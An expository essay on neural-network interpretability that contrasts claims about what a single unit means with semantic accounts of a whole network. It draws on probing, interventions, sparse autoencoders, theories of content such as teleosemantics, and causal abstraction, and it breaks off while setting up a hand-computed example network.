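# Interpreting a neural network component: giving a semantics for its parts versus saying what a neuron means

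## Two kinds of claim about a network's parts

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through many simple elements. Engineers choose how the elements connect and how training adjusts them, but nobody writes down what each element is for. Interpretability is the attempt to find this out. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as explaining what AI systems are doing in terms a human can understand. Mechanistic interpretability looks for that explanation in a network's internal workings.

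Researchers often say they have interpreted part of a neural network, and they may be making either of two claims. A semantic account assigns meanings to many internal elements so that the network's workings make sense together. A meaning claim is narrower and states what the activity of one element means. The two are easy to confuse because both are usually called "interpretation."

### Neurons, directions and interventions

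A neuron takes in numbers from several others and puts out one number. Typically it multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function; training adjusts the weights. A neuron's output on a given input is its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) treat this as a reason to suspect that individual neurons might be meaningful variables.

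A layer's activations on one input form a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in this activation space gives each neuron a fixed weight. If φ is the list of weights and h(x) the layer's activations on input x, the activity along the direction is the weighted sum φᵀh(x). A single neuron is the special case where that neuron has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that inside some blocks of a transformer (the design behind current language models) a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which sets the neuron axes apart from other directions. No operation does this in the residual stream, the running total that the layers read from and add to, so there is little reason to expect meanings to line up with individual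 neurons there.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train on another network's activations to find interesting directions without choosing them beforehand. Its encoder turns the activations h into a longer list z in which most entries are zero. Its decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary D, so that h ≈ Dz. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ on average, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises many or large entries, and λ sets the balance. Each entry of z is the activation of one learned feature. Training does not name the features. Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that a person or another language model still has to look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common.

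Neurons, directions and learned features are all units, meaning single internal elements whose activity is a number. The word "feature" alone doesn't reliably show which kind of unit a writer means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and the nodes of a circuit among the things the word can refer to. A worse confusion is that "feature" sometimes names a component of the network and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace this confusion to a failure to separate vehicle from content, as philosophers do. The vehicle is the component, the internal state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents, such as the curve or the bridge.

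An intervention sets an internal value by hand and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to do on paper. Their network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and two neurons:

- H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is H₁ + H₂ − 1.8, and it counts as "true" if it exceeds zero, which happens only when both inputs are 1. On the input (0, 1), the neurons take the values −0.34 and 0.94, so the output is −1.2, which counts as "false". If an experimenter then sets H₁ to 1.34, the output rises to 0.48 and changes to "true".

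### The form of each claim

A meaning claim has the form "when this unit is active, that signifies P". Existing tools produce similar sentences. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) quotes a label that OpenAI's GPT-4 produced for a neuron in the much smaller GPT-2, "this neuron activates for military related words". In *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several language-model agents to explain neurons, the instructions call for sentences that begin with "This neuron activates when" or a close variant. Strictly, these sentences are weaker than meaning claims because they describe only what activates the neuron. For example, burning toast can activate a smoke alarm, but few people would say that the alarm signifies burnt toast.

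Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical neuron for which inferring what it signifies from when it activates looks safer. Its activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Raising or lowering the activation by hand also shifts the network's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. From these two facts, they conclude that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue. The first fact concerns what comes before the neuron in the computation and the second concerns what comes after, and a real neuron could easily have one property without the other.

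The choice of what to substitute for P is less obvious than the formula suggests. Chalmers distinguishes interpretation in terms of concepts (*cat*, *election*) from interpretation in terms of propositions, which can be true or false, and attitudes to them, such as belief or desire. If units for *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and the two labels don't show which. Most published labels name concepts. For a simple detector, one can usually supply the missing proposition ("the word 'blue' is here"), but doing so requires further interpretation.

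P also does not always have a ready name. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), a study of the image classifier GoogLeNet, describes several neurons that all seem to detect floppy ears but respond to slightly different degrees of droopiness, lengths and surroundings. The label "floppy ear" fits all of them but omits these differences. The study therefore pairs each neuron with a picture and treats reducing it to words as a loss of information.

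A semantic account maps a network's internal elements to meanings. The elements may be neurons, directions, groups of neurons or the operations that connect them, and some may have no meaning assigned. The account must also relate these meanings to one another. If the network computes element C from elements A and B, then the meaning of C should depend in a corresponding way on the meanings of A and B. Causal abstraction, a relation in which a simpler causal model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network, is one way to make this requirement exact. In an informal note, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares interpreting a network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with a neuron or direction in the role of a variable or memory location. In this analogy, a meaning claim describes what one memory location holds, while a semantic account is closer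 to an annotated listing of the program.

### An interpretation as a partial mapping

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) gives the most explicit definition of such a mapping. It uses category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine, to represent a model as a diagram whose wires are variables and whose boxes are processes that turn some variables into others. The diagram alone has no meaning for a human reader. An interpretation adds meaning through a partial mapping from the model's parts to a collection of "human-friendly" terms.

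The mapping has two parts. The abstract interpretation labels variables and processes. For example, a variable V in an image model might correspond to brightness. The concrete interpretation labels particular values, such as V = 0 for dark and V = 1 for bright. Without it, one would not know whether a high value of V means a bright image or a dark one. The concrete interpretation also depends on the abstract one, because a value of 0.5 has no meaning until one knows whether its variable represents brightness or size.

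Tull and colleagues' worked example is a model that predicts how slippery the ground outside a house will be. The abstract part of the interpretation labels the variables season, rain, sprinkler, wetness and slipperiness, and labels the process leading from season to rain "average rainfall". In the concrete part, the sprinkler's two values mean off and on, and a positive value r of the rain variable means r millimetres. Slipperiness runs from 0 to 1, and numbers outside that range have no interpretation. Such gaps are normal, and Tull and colleagues expect most interpretations not to be complete, which would require an abstract label for every variable and process. They require the abstract and concrete parts to agree wherever both apply, and a process can have a label only if its input and output variables do.

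In these terms, a meaning claim specifies only one variable and a few of its values. For the blue neuron, the variable is the presence of "blue". Values near zero mean "blue" is absent, and large values mean it is present.

The definition specifies what an interpretation is but not what makes one correct. Tull and colleagues acknowledge that they have not specified what counts as human-friendly, but the larger gap is that a mapping can satisfy every condition and still be false of the network. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) maps the states of networks to the interpretations of a formal logic. It shows that if the mapping is unrestricted, virtually any network counts as encoding any body of knowledge, which makes the notion of encoding empty.

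### Why neither claim entails the other

The two-neuron network of Geiger and colleagues shows that a semantic account can hold even when no single neuron has the meaning one would expect. The network computes "x₁ and x₂", so one would expect H₁ to carry the first input and H₂ the second. Activation records would support this, since H₁ is 0.94 or 0.60 when x₁ is 1, and 0 or −0.34 when x₁ is 0, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the cases perfectly.

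An intervention shows that H₁ does not carry the first input. The network runs on (0, 1), but H₁ is set to 0.60, the value it takes on (1, 1). If H₁ carried the first input, the network should now treat both inputs as true and answer "true". Instead, the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false". Geiger and colleagues then rotate the pair (H₁, H₂) by 20 degrees, which undoes the rotation built into the weights, and get two new coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂ exactly. Swapping values along these coordinates gives the right answer every time. The account that fits these results assigns "first input" and "second input" to two directions, each a mixture of both neurons, and assigns no meaning to either neuron alone.

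Directions are units too, so the account of this network still implies two claims about meaning, though not about neurons. This is less true when a meaning belongs to a large group. d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe a network that takes two pictures of handwritten digits and determines whether the first digit is smaller. Each picture has 28 × 28 pixels, and the 784 input neurons for the first picture stand for the variable x only jointly. The output neuron gives the truth value of "x is smaller than y", and the hidden neurons in encodings of this sort typically have no intended meaning. In other encodings, which they call neurons-as-atoms, each neuron stands for one proposition, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A semantic account of that kind consists of claims about what each neuron means, so it implies all of them. Whether a semantics for a network implies claims about what individual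 units mean therefore depends on what it assigns meanings to.

The gap is plainer in the other direction, because even an entirely correct label on the blue neuron would not explain how the network recognises the word, what else happens on the way to the output, or how the network does anything unrelated to blue. Barez and colleagues make the similar point that finding a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests does not show that the model encodes refusal only in that direction, or that the direction fully captures how it does so. Scale makes the problem worse. Davies and Khakzar discuss an SAE study with up to 34 million learned features, one of which responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images, and they ask how many of the others are as easy to interpret. Even a large set of correct labels would not amount to a semantic account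 without an explanation of how the labelled units affect one another.

### What people mean by "semantics"

Some of the trouble comes from the word "semantics" itself. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) finds that the deep learning literature uses it ambiguously. In one use, a network has semantic features if its internal representations match categories a human would recognise, such as the whiskers and paws that identify a cat. In another, the word covers any internal representation, whether or not a person could make sense of it. Some writers have resorted to phrases like "semantically meaningful representations" to distinguish the first use from the second. Browne and Swift follow semiotics, the study of signs, where semantics is the relation between a sign and what it signifies. Tull and colleagues use the word as is standard in categorical logic, where a model's semantics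 is its concrete implementation, the sets and functions behind the diagram. The interpretation adds human meanings only afterwards.

"Representation" has the same problem. Chalmers notes, as do Williams and colleagues, that machine learning researchers often use the word for any internal pattern of activity. They all reserve it for something that stands for or carries information about something else. In the loose sense, "this layer has semantic representations" is true of every layer in every network, so the claim is uninformative.

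The sign-and-signified sense of "meaning" does not settle what evidence is needed to show that a neuron has a meaning. Browne and Swift hold that whether a hidden unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably it correlates with the English concept. By that standard, H₁ in the two-neuron network means "the first input is 1", because the correlation is perfect. But the swap shows that the network does not use H₁ to carry the first input. Correlation may be enough for some purposes, but it is a weaker standard than the one Barez and colleagues apply to the blue neuron, so two researchers can agree on all the measurements and still disagree about whether a neuron has a meaning.

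### Semantic and algorithmic interpretation

Davies and Khakzar divide the field differently, into semantic and algorithmic interpretation. Semantic interpretation is the study of what properties a network has learned to represent and how these contribute to its behaviour. For example, researchers might ask whether a vision model represents spatial relations, or whether a language model represents syntactic dependencies. Algorithmic interpretation is the study of what operations the network performs over its representations and what algorithm they make up. It typically involves studying circuits, which are parts of the network that together carry out some operation. Chalmers makes nearly the same distinction, between representational and algorithmic interpretability.

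One example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence the way it went the first time. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it predicts "ley", because "ley" followed "Durs" earlier in the text. The operation is the same whatever the text is about, so someone could understand the circuit thoroughly without learning whether any unit in the model stands for a surname.

A meaning claim falls on the semantic side of this division, but a semantic account, despite its name, covers both sides. In the slippery-ground model, the label "average rainfall" is attached to a process and describes what the model does with the season, so a full account in the style of Tull and colleagues includes some algorithmic interpretation. Davies and Khakzar count causal abstraction among the few attempts to join the two sides, and in 2024 they judged that existing work had done so only for toy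 models or for a single layer at a time.

### What each claim has to show

For a meaning claim about one unit:

- Is the unit active when P holds, and inactive when it does not?
- Does the later computation use the unit's activity in a way that fits P?
- Why P, and not some narrower, broader or merely correlated condition?
- Does the unit's activity signify anything besides P?

For a semantic account of a network:

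- Which elements receive meanings, and how much of the behaviour depends on those that do not?
- Do the assigned meanings stand in the relations that the network's computation requires?
- Does the account predict what happens when someone changes an internal value?
- Could a different assignment of meanings do equally well?

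## Philosophical arguments: what would make it true that a unit means something

A claim about what a unit means needs evidence, and there must also be a fact that would make the claim true. A unit's activation is only a number. If a high value stands for a horse, some fact about the network, its training or its surroundings makes this so. Philosophers have spent decades looking for the corresponding fact about brain states, and one can try most of their proposals on a trained network.

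### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" can name either a vehicle or its content, and the blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* shows how easily writers switch between the two meanings. In one 2020 paper, Olah and colleagues used it for vehicles when they wrote that "features are connected by weights", and for content when they described neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features".

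This usage treats two research questions as one. The first is about content, such as whether an image classifier represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things. The second is about the vehicle, such as whether a single neuron or a direction carries that content, and in which layer. Someone who claims that a unit means something has already picked a vehicle and is asserting its content.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes the vehicle to be the whole pattern of activations over the inputs that make up a task, arguing that an activation on one input carries no information by itself. If we know only that a unit has the value 3.2 on a certain photograph, we can infer nothing about the photograph. The value is informative only when compared with the unit's values on other inputs. One pattern can carry several contents at once, such as the grammatical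 number of a sentence's nouns and the structure of the whole sentence, so finding one content does not rule out others.

### The disjunction problem

Suppose that a network writes captions for photographs, and that one of its units is active on every photograph of a horse. The unit is also active on cows photographed at night, and on nothing else. Two meaning claims fit this record:

- The unit signifies that a horse is present, and it is wrong about cows at night.
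- The unit signifies that a horse or a cow at night is present, and it is never wrong.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace this kind of puzzle to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. One solution would be to say that the unit means whatever its activity correlates with best. We can measure this with mutual information, defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y.

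Suppose that, of 1,000 photographs, 100 show horses, 20 show cows at night and 880 show other things. The unit's activity then carries about 0.39 bits of information about whether there is a horse. It carries about 0.53 bits about whether there is a horse or a cow at night, which is the maximum possible because the unit's activity fully determines the answer. The second claim therefore fits the best correlation. A claim of that sort always will, since anyone can take the cases where a unit seems to go wrong and add them to its content with an "or", so by this standard no unit ever makes a mistake. Collecting more photographs of cows at night would not help, because it would only make the estimates of both correlations more precise.

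"Horse" is the simpler interpretation in English, but preferring it for that reason requires a further argument that the network's units follow English vocabulary.

Even when a unit never seems to go wrong, there are several candidates for what it means. Landau and Keren point out that many things lie on the causal path between an animal and the state it produces, including the pattern of reflected light, and the state correlates with all of them. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of simple cells in the visual cortex, whose activity correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture. Correlation gives no reason to choose one of these as the meaning. The problem is worse in larger artificial networks. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations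 between activations and target properties grows with model size.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property P if it carries information about P, the system uses that information to perform its task, and a particular activation can, at least in principle, misrepresent P. She offers these three conditions as common starting points for philosophers with different theories, and gives a test for each.

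Researchers test for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict P from the activations. If the probe succeeds on inputs that were not in its training data, the activations carry information about P. The mutual information between the activations and P is at least H(P) − L, where H(P) is the entropy of P and L is the probe's average cross-entropy loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the truth.

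To test for use, an experimenter changes the activations so that probes for P give uncertain results, while probes for other properties give the same results as before. If the network's output then gets worse in a way that fits P, the network was using the information. For example, suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with 99% probability on "is" and 1% on "are". If the intervention moves this to 50% each, the model has lost the information about whether the subject is singular. If it moves the probability to "was" instead, the output may be worse, but this does not show that the model was using grammatical number.

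Nobody knows in advance how the later layers use the information, so an intervention that stops one probe from recovering it might still leave it available to those layers. Harding therefore argues that the intervention should work against every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers. In practice, an experimenter trains several such probes and treats them as a sample.

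The test for misrepresentation starts with an error by the model. In Harding's invented example, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that the probes now classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation had misrepresented the word.

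The first two tests distinguish encoded information, which someone can recover from a unit, from used information, which the network's later computation depends on. A probe tests only whether information is encoded. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same distinction between representation formation (the path from input to activations) and representation use (the path from activations to output).

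The third test helps somewhat with the horse unit. An experimenter shows the network a cow at night and sets the unit close to zero. If the caption changes from "a horse in a field" to "a cow in a field", the unit had misrepresented the cow as a horse. On the rival reading the unit made no error, so the improvement would be hard to explain. But if the same unit were in a network that warns drivers about large animals on the road, setting it to zero would make the output worse, and the case for an error would disappear. Harding accepts that the verdict depends on the task. She stipulates the task and treats representation as relative to it.

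Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks this gives up too much. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre and between any other two places in the city, and it would be odd to say that the map represents Toronto separately for each trip. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

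Misrepresentation is not on the list. Harding wants it there because correct representation should explain success and incorrect representation failure. Yetman replies that the connection is looser, since someone who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map on which only the highways are correct. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also leaves the condition out, as redundant for its purposes.

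Yetman's examples show that one can't infer the accuracy of a representation from how well the system performs, but they don't solve the disjunction problem. The horse unit seems to meet all four conditions for "horse" and all four for "horse or cow at night". Since the conditions are sufficient, the unit would represent both, and the question of whether it was wrong about the cow would have no answer.

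### What fixes the content

Harding's tests need a candidate P, and they take their standard of success from the task. A theory of content is supposed to explain where P comes from. Chalmers sorts most such theories by two principles. Information principles base a state's content on what causes the state, while use principles base it on the state's effects.

In the simplest causal and informational theories, a state represents whatever normally causes it, or whatever it carries information about. Interpretability researchers use a similar idea when they look at the inputs that activate a unit. This simple version faces the disjunction problem. Fred Dretske, who did most to develop the informational approach, did not hold it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that carrying information is factive for Dretske, meaning that a state can carry the information that there is a horse only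 if there is one. If representing were just carrying information, false representation would be impossible.

Dretske therefore brought in a learning period, during which a state acquires the function of indicating something. Once it has that function, it can fail to perform it. In a neural network the obvious learning period is training, but whether this helps depends on the training data. If the data included cows at night captioned "cow", training tended to reduce the unit's response to them, which is a reason to call that response an error. If the data included no cows at night, the unit's behaviour in training fits both contents equally well. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a different objection, that the learning period presupposes a system already organised to use the indicator. This is a serious problem for explaining how representation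 first arises, but less serious for someone who grants that a network represents something and wants to know what.

**Teleosemantics.** Dretske's later view is a form of teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain representation in terms of function and that Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped earlier animals survive. Making a thumping noise is not its function, because the noise does not explain why there are hearts. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood but fails to perform it. Teleosemantics treats misrepresentation as the same kind of failure. A state that has the function of indicating horses, or of enabling the animal to respond to them, represents horses even when a cow triggers it.

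Its supporters disagree about which part of the system matters. Millikan emphasises the consumer, the process that uses the state, whereas Karen Neander emphasises the producer. This could affect whether the horse unit's state is false when a cow at night activates it. If later layers use the unit to write "horse", that use succeeds only when a horse is there, so the state is false. But perhaps the earlier layers responded exactly as they should to a dark shape with that outline, and the problem is the lighting. Harding notes that theorists in Neander's tradition usually deny that such an uncooperative environment produces misrepresentation.

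Training seems a good substitute for evolution, with the advantage that engineers write down the objective. Modern practice complicates this because, as Harding observes, language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and people then use them for tasks that none of the stages targeted. A deeper worry is that training rewards the output of the whole network, not the accuracy of any single unit. A network could caption horses perfectly with a unit that responds to horses, cows at night and parking meters, as long as other units cancel out its responses to cows and parking meters. Training would have shaped that unit, but not to indicate horses. Teleosemantics may then assign a function to a group of units but none to the individual unit that a meaning claim is about.

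The best-known objection to teleosemantics is Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. The copy behaves like the original, but it has no evolutionary history, so on the classical theory its internal states have no content. Similarly, a random number generator could happen to produce exactly the weights of the trained captioning network. Every activation would be the same and every intervention would have the same effect, but on the classical theory only the trained network would have a horse unit. If the theory is right, no experiment on the weights and activations alone could establish what a unit means. Some people will take this as a reason to study training, and others as a reason to reject the theory.

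Nicholas Shea keeps functions but does not require them to have evolved. In Shea's summary, a representation is an internal state that has an exploitable relation to the world, such as correlation, and interacts with other internal states to help the system perform a task. The system must have a stable tendency to perform the task, and either learning or natural selection can stabilise that tendency. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first but thinks it would acquire them by learning from feedback.

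This suits trained networks much better than a theory that requires evolution. It also allows a definite answer about the horse unit whenever the network's success at its task depends on telling horses from cows. The random twin remains awkward. Developers often stop changing a network's weights before they release it, so the twin might never learn anything, and then it would never acquire contents, however long people used it. Landau and Keren include design among Shea's sources of function, so perhaps the twin would acquire contents if an engineer tested it and kept it because it worked.

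**Functional role** theories hold that a state's content depends on its role among the system's other states. The horse unit would mean *horse* because, for instance, it raises the activity of units for saddles and manes and lowers the activity of units for udders. History does not matter, so the random twin has the same contents as the original. But the meaning of one unit now depends on the meanings of others and on the unit's place in a larger algorithm. Chalmers reports a widely held view that theories based on information work well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, while theories based on use handle abstract concepts better but often leave the content indeterminate. Many theories now combine the two.

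Use alone may not settle what a unit in a language model means. A model that has received only text might have a unit with all the right connections to units for "saddle" and "mane", yet it would be unclear whether the unit is about horses or the word "horse". Harding describes two repairs: adding a separate account of reference, perhaps a causal one, or extending the functional role beyond the model into the world.

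A unit's meaning might also come from a match between the structure of a model's activity and the structure of the world. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses models in which activity along certain dimensions follows the order in time of the events that a prompt mentions. Such a match does not require contact with the events themselves. But structural matches are easy to find, and this one could be a by-product of a match with patterns in the text. Williams concludes that a correspondence gives a state real-world content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains its success at a task. Every theory in this section that can count the cow as a mistake needs something beyond correlation, and most find it in a task or in what later processes do.

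### Three levels of representation

Baker and colleagues distinguish three ways of thinking about representation, which they call levels, and argue that each suits different research.

| Level | What counts as a representation | What it is good for | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | Any state that depends statistically on something else | Studying mathematical properties of activations | Nothing |
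| 2. Usable | A state with information relevant to a goal, in a format that a later process could read | Explaining how a system could perform a task, or adapting a model to a new one | A response that would not serve the assumed goal, or that the assumed reader would get wrong |
| 3. Used | A state that in fact affects later processing or behaviour | Explaining how a system does perform a task, and where a given mistake came from | A state with the effect that would suit something absent |

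Experiments in which people and monkeys judge the overall direction of a field of moving dots illustrate the difference between Levels 2 and 3. Many parts of the nervous system carry information about the directions of individual dots. All of these parts count as representations at Level 2, but only those that influence the final judgement count at Level 3.

Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, and they give a case where Level 3 is the wrong choice. Someone has memorised a foreign phrase by sound, without understanding it. The memory has little effect on behaviour now, but it will matter once the person learns the language, so a researcher studying learning would not want to ignore it.

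At Level 1, the horse unit represents horses, but also "horses or cows at night" and anything else it correlates with. Level 2 allows for error once a researcher assumes a goal. Baker and colleagues give the example of a face area in the brain that responds to electrical outlets. This response is a mistake if the area's job is to find other humans, but a neuroscientist has to assume that this is its job. Level 3 only partly replaces this assumption with a fact. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog to snap at them, but they still disagree about whether its content is closer to "frog food" or to "small moving objects". Showing that a state has effects does not establish that those effects favour one content over its close rivals.

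Distinguishing the levels settles some disputes. If one researcher says that a unit represents horses because a probe succeeds, and another denies it because an intervention has no effect, they may agree on every fact and be using "represents" at different levels. In practice, people mix the levels. Baker and colleagues note that neuroscientists often report a correlation and call it a "representation", which suggests that the brain uses it. In their informal poll at a 2024 conference, some researchers reported thinking about representation at a higher level than the one they published at, and none reported the reverse.

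### Does interpretability overlook error?

The disjunction problem affects a common way of identifying what units mean. A researcher who looks for a network's horse unit by searching for one that is active only on horses will miss a horse unit that sometimes activates on other things by mistake. The researcher may even classify that unit as polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, when it has one meaning and makes some mistakes. A method that only records what activates a unit therefore can't detect misrepresentation. The teleosemantic remedy is to ask what training optimised the unit to do, as well as what it does.

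The criticism is fair when applied to methods that label units from their activation records, but it is weaker against interventions, since Harding's third test is a procedure for finding misrepresentation. Two other replies reject the remedy.

According to one account, a state is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions. Suppose a network that fills in the missing half of a photograph receives the back half of a cow at night. Its horse unit becomes active, and the network draws a mane where the cow has horns. The unit has led to a wrong prediction, as the rest of the photograph shows. If the network had divided its probability between a mane and horns, "horse or cow at night" would have been an accurate description of the unit. This account doesn't depend on history, so it gives the same answer for the random twin, and an experimenter can check it.

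It works less well where a model can predict well by producing something false. A language model that continues a flat-earth pamphlet with "the earth is flat" has predicted the text correctly, but the sentence is false.

The other reply is that no single semantics is the right one. Someone predicting what a network will do needs to know that the unit responds to cows at night and what happens next. The prediction is the same whether or not this response is called an error. Williams and colleagues defend a similar pluralism about how to divide a network into parts. The number of features a sparse autoencoder yields depends on the experimenter's choices, and many researchers treat this as a sign that they have not yet found the true set. Williams and colleagues question whether there is a true set, and suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention.

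This is persuasive for forecasting and control, but some questions are about error itself. A model that gives a user false information may be mistaken or lying, and on the usual definition a liar does not believe what it asserts. To tell the two apart from the inside, we have to find out whether an internal state misrepresented the facts or got them right. If both readings of the state are equally good, there is no answer. The criticism therefore seems right that error matters and that we can't identify it from activation records, but it doesn't follow that we can identify it only from a unit's training history.

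### Concepts and propositions

All of this assumes that the horse unit's content is a proposition, such as *there is a horse here*, and not just the concept *horse*. Chalmers's distinction between the two affects what counts as an error, because activating on a cow is a mistake only if the unit has propositional content. Similarly, if a language model's horse unit is active on the sentence "there are no horses in this field", that is a mistake if the unit signifies the presence of a horse, but expected if it carries the concept, because the sentence mentions horses.

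There is some evidence that networks represent whole propositions. Chalmers discusses a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes could detect from its activations whether propositions such as *there is a black tile on e4* were true, and changing the activations to match a white tile led to moves that suited a white tile. Feng and colleagues recovered propositions such as *Greg lives in Italy* by training one probe for names, another for countries, and a third to find which name went with which country. The third probe is needed because units for *Greg* and *Italy* could both be active when someone else lives in Italy.

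The activity of a network's units may not encode all of its propositional attitudes, such as beliefs. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time, from dispositional ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that in a neural network, activations would encode occurrent attitudes and weights would encode dispositional ones. A list of what every unit means on a given input would then leave out most of what the network believes, if it believes anything.

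Even a whole proposition does not determine whether a state is in error, because a system can have different attitudes to the same proposition. Chalmers's simplest example is a thermostat, which represents the current temperature and also has a goal temperature. In a room at 60 degrees, a state with the content *the temperature is 70 degrees* is a mistake if it is the thermostat's reading, but not if it is the setting.

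## Formal theory: assigning meanings across a whole network

Several of the philosophical theories base a state's meaning partly on what the rest of the system does with it. Causal abstraction turns this idea into a condition that researchers can test on a whole network. The condition also adds a check missing from Tull and colleagues' definition of an interpretation, which allows a well-formed mapping from a model's parts to human terms to be false of the model.

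In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that in one sense we already have a complete causal explanation of any neural network, because its weights and activation functions account for every output, but nobody can understand an explanation in that form. They therefore look for the conditions under which a simpler algorithm, whose variables people can interpret, faithfully describes the same network.

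### Causal models

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that calculates its value from the values of other variables. Running a model M means applying the rules in order until every variable has a value, and Run(M) is the resulting list of values.

An intervention i replaces the rules for some variables with constants, and M_i is the model after this change. For example, if an experimenter holds a variable at 1, it stays at 1 whatever happens to the variables it used to depend on. Setting a model's input variables is also an intervention.

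Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a circuit with seven variables as their example. The inputs A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄ are each 0 or 1, and the rules for the other variables are:

- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

C therefore represents whether the two pairs have the same relation, meaning that the items match in both pairs or differ in both. Psychologists call this task hierarchical equality and use it to test abstract reasoning. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not shown that they can. Some researchers have argued that the task needs explicit symbols and that neural networks could not learn it in a way that generalises.

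On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), B₁ is 0, B₂ is 1 and C is 0, so the answer is "no". If an experimenter holds B₁ at 1 without changing the inputs, C becomes 1.

### The condition for abstraction

A neural network is a causal model too, with neurons as variables and with rules that come from the weights. Let L be the low-level model (the network) and H the high-level model (the circuit). Two maps connect them:

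- τ translates states. It takes a complete list of the network's values and gives a complete list of the circuit's values.
- ω translates interventions. It takes a change to some neurons and gives a change to some of the circuit's variables.

H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i in a chosen set,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

We get the left side by changing the network, running it and translating the result. We get the right side by translating the change first, then making it in the circuit and running the circuit. The results must be the same. Both maps may be partial, so some network states and interventions may have no translation. But they must be surjective, so every circuit state and intervention must have a counterpart in the network.

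Assigning meanings across a whole network requires much more than matching its outputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the formulas "(p and q) or r" and "(p or r) and (q or r)", which have the same truth value on every input. A model trained only on inputs and outputs could learn either one. To find out which it learned, someone has to change the values the model computes between input and output.

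In the most common version, τ and ω come from an alignment. For each variable X of the circuit, an alignment specifies a set of neurons Π_X and a map π_X from the values of those neurons to the values of X. Each neuron belongs to at most one set, and the alignment assigns no meaning to neurons that belong to none. The sets correspond roughly to what Tull and colleagues call the abstract interpretation, which labels variables, and the maps correspond roughly to what they call the concrete interpretation, which labels values. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any alignment amounts to dropping the unused neurons, merging each set of neurons into one variable, and then merging values that the circuit does not distinguish.

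The condition does not guarantee that H is easier to understand than L. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one.

### A network to compute by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a small network, with weights chosen by hand, that the circuit abstracts. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. With ReLU(n) = max(0, n), its neurons are:

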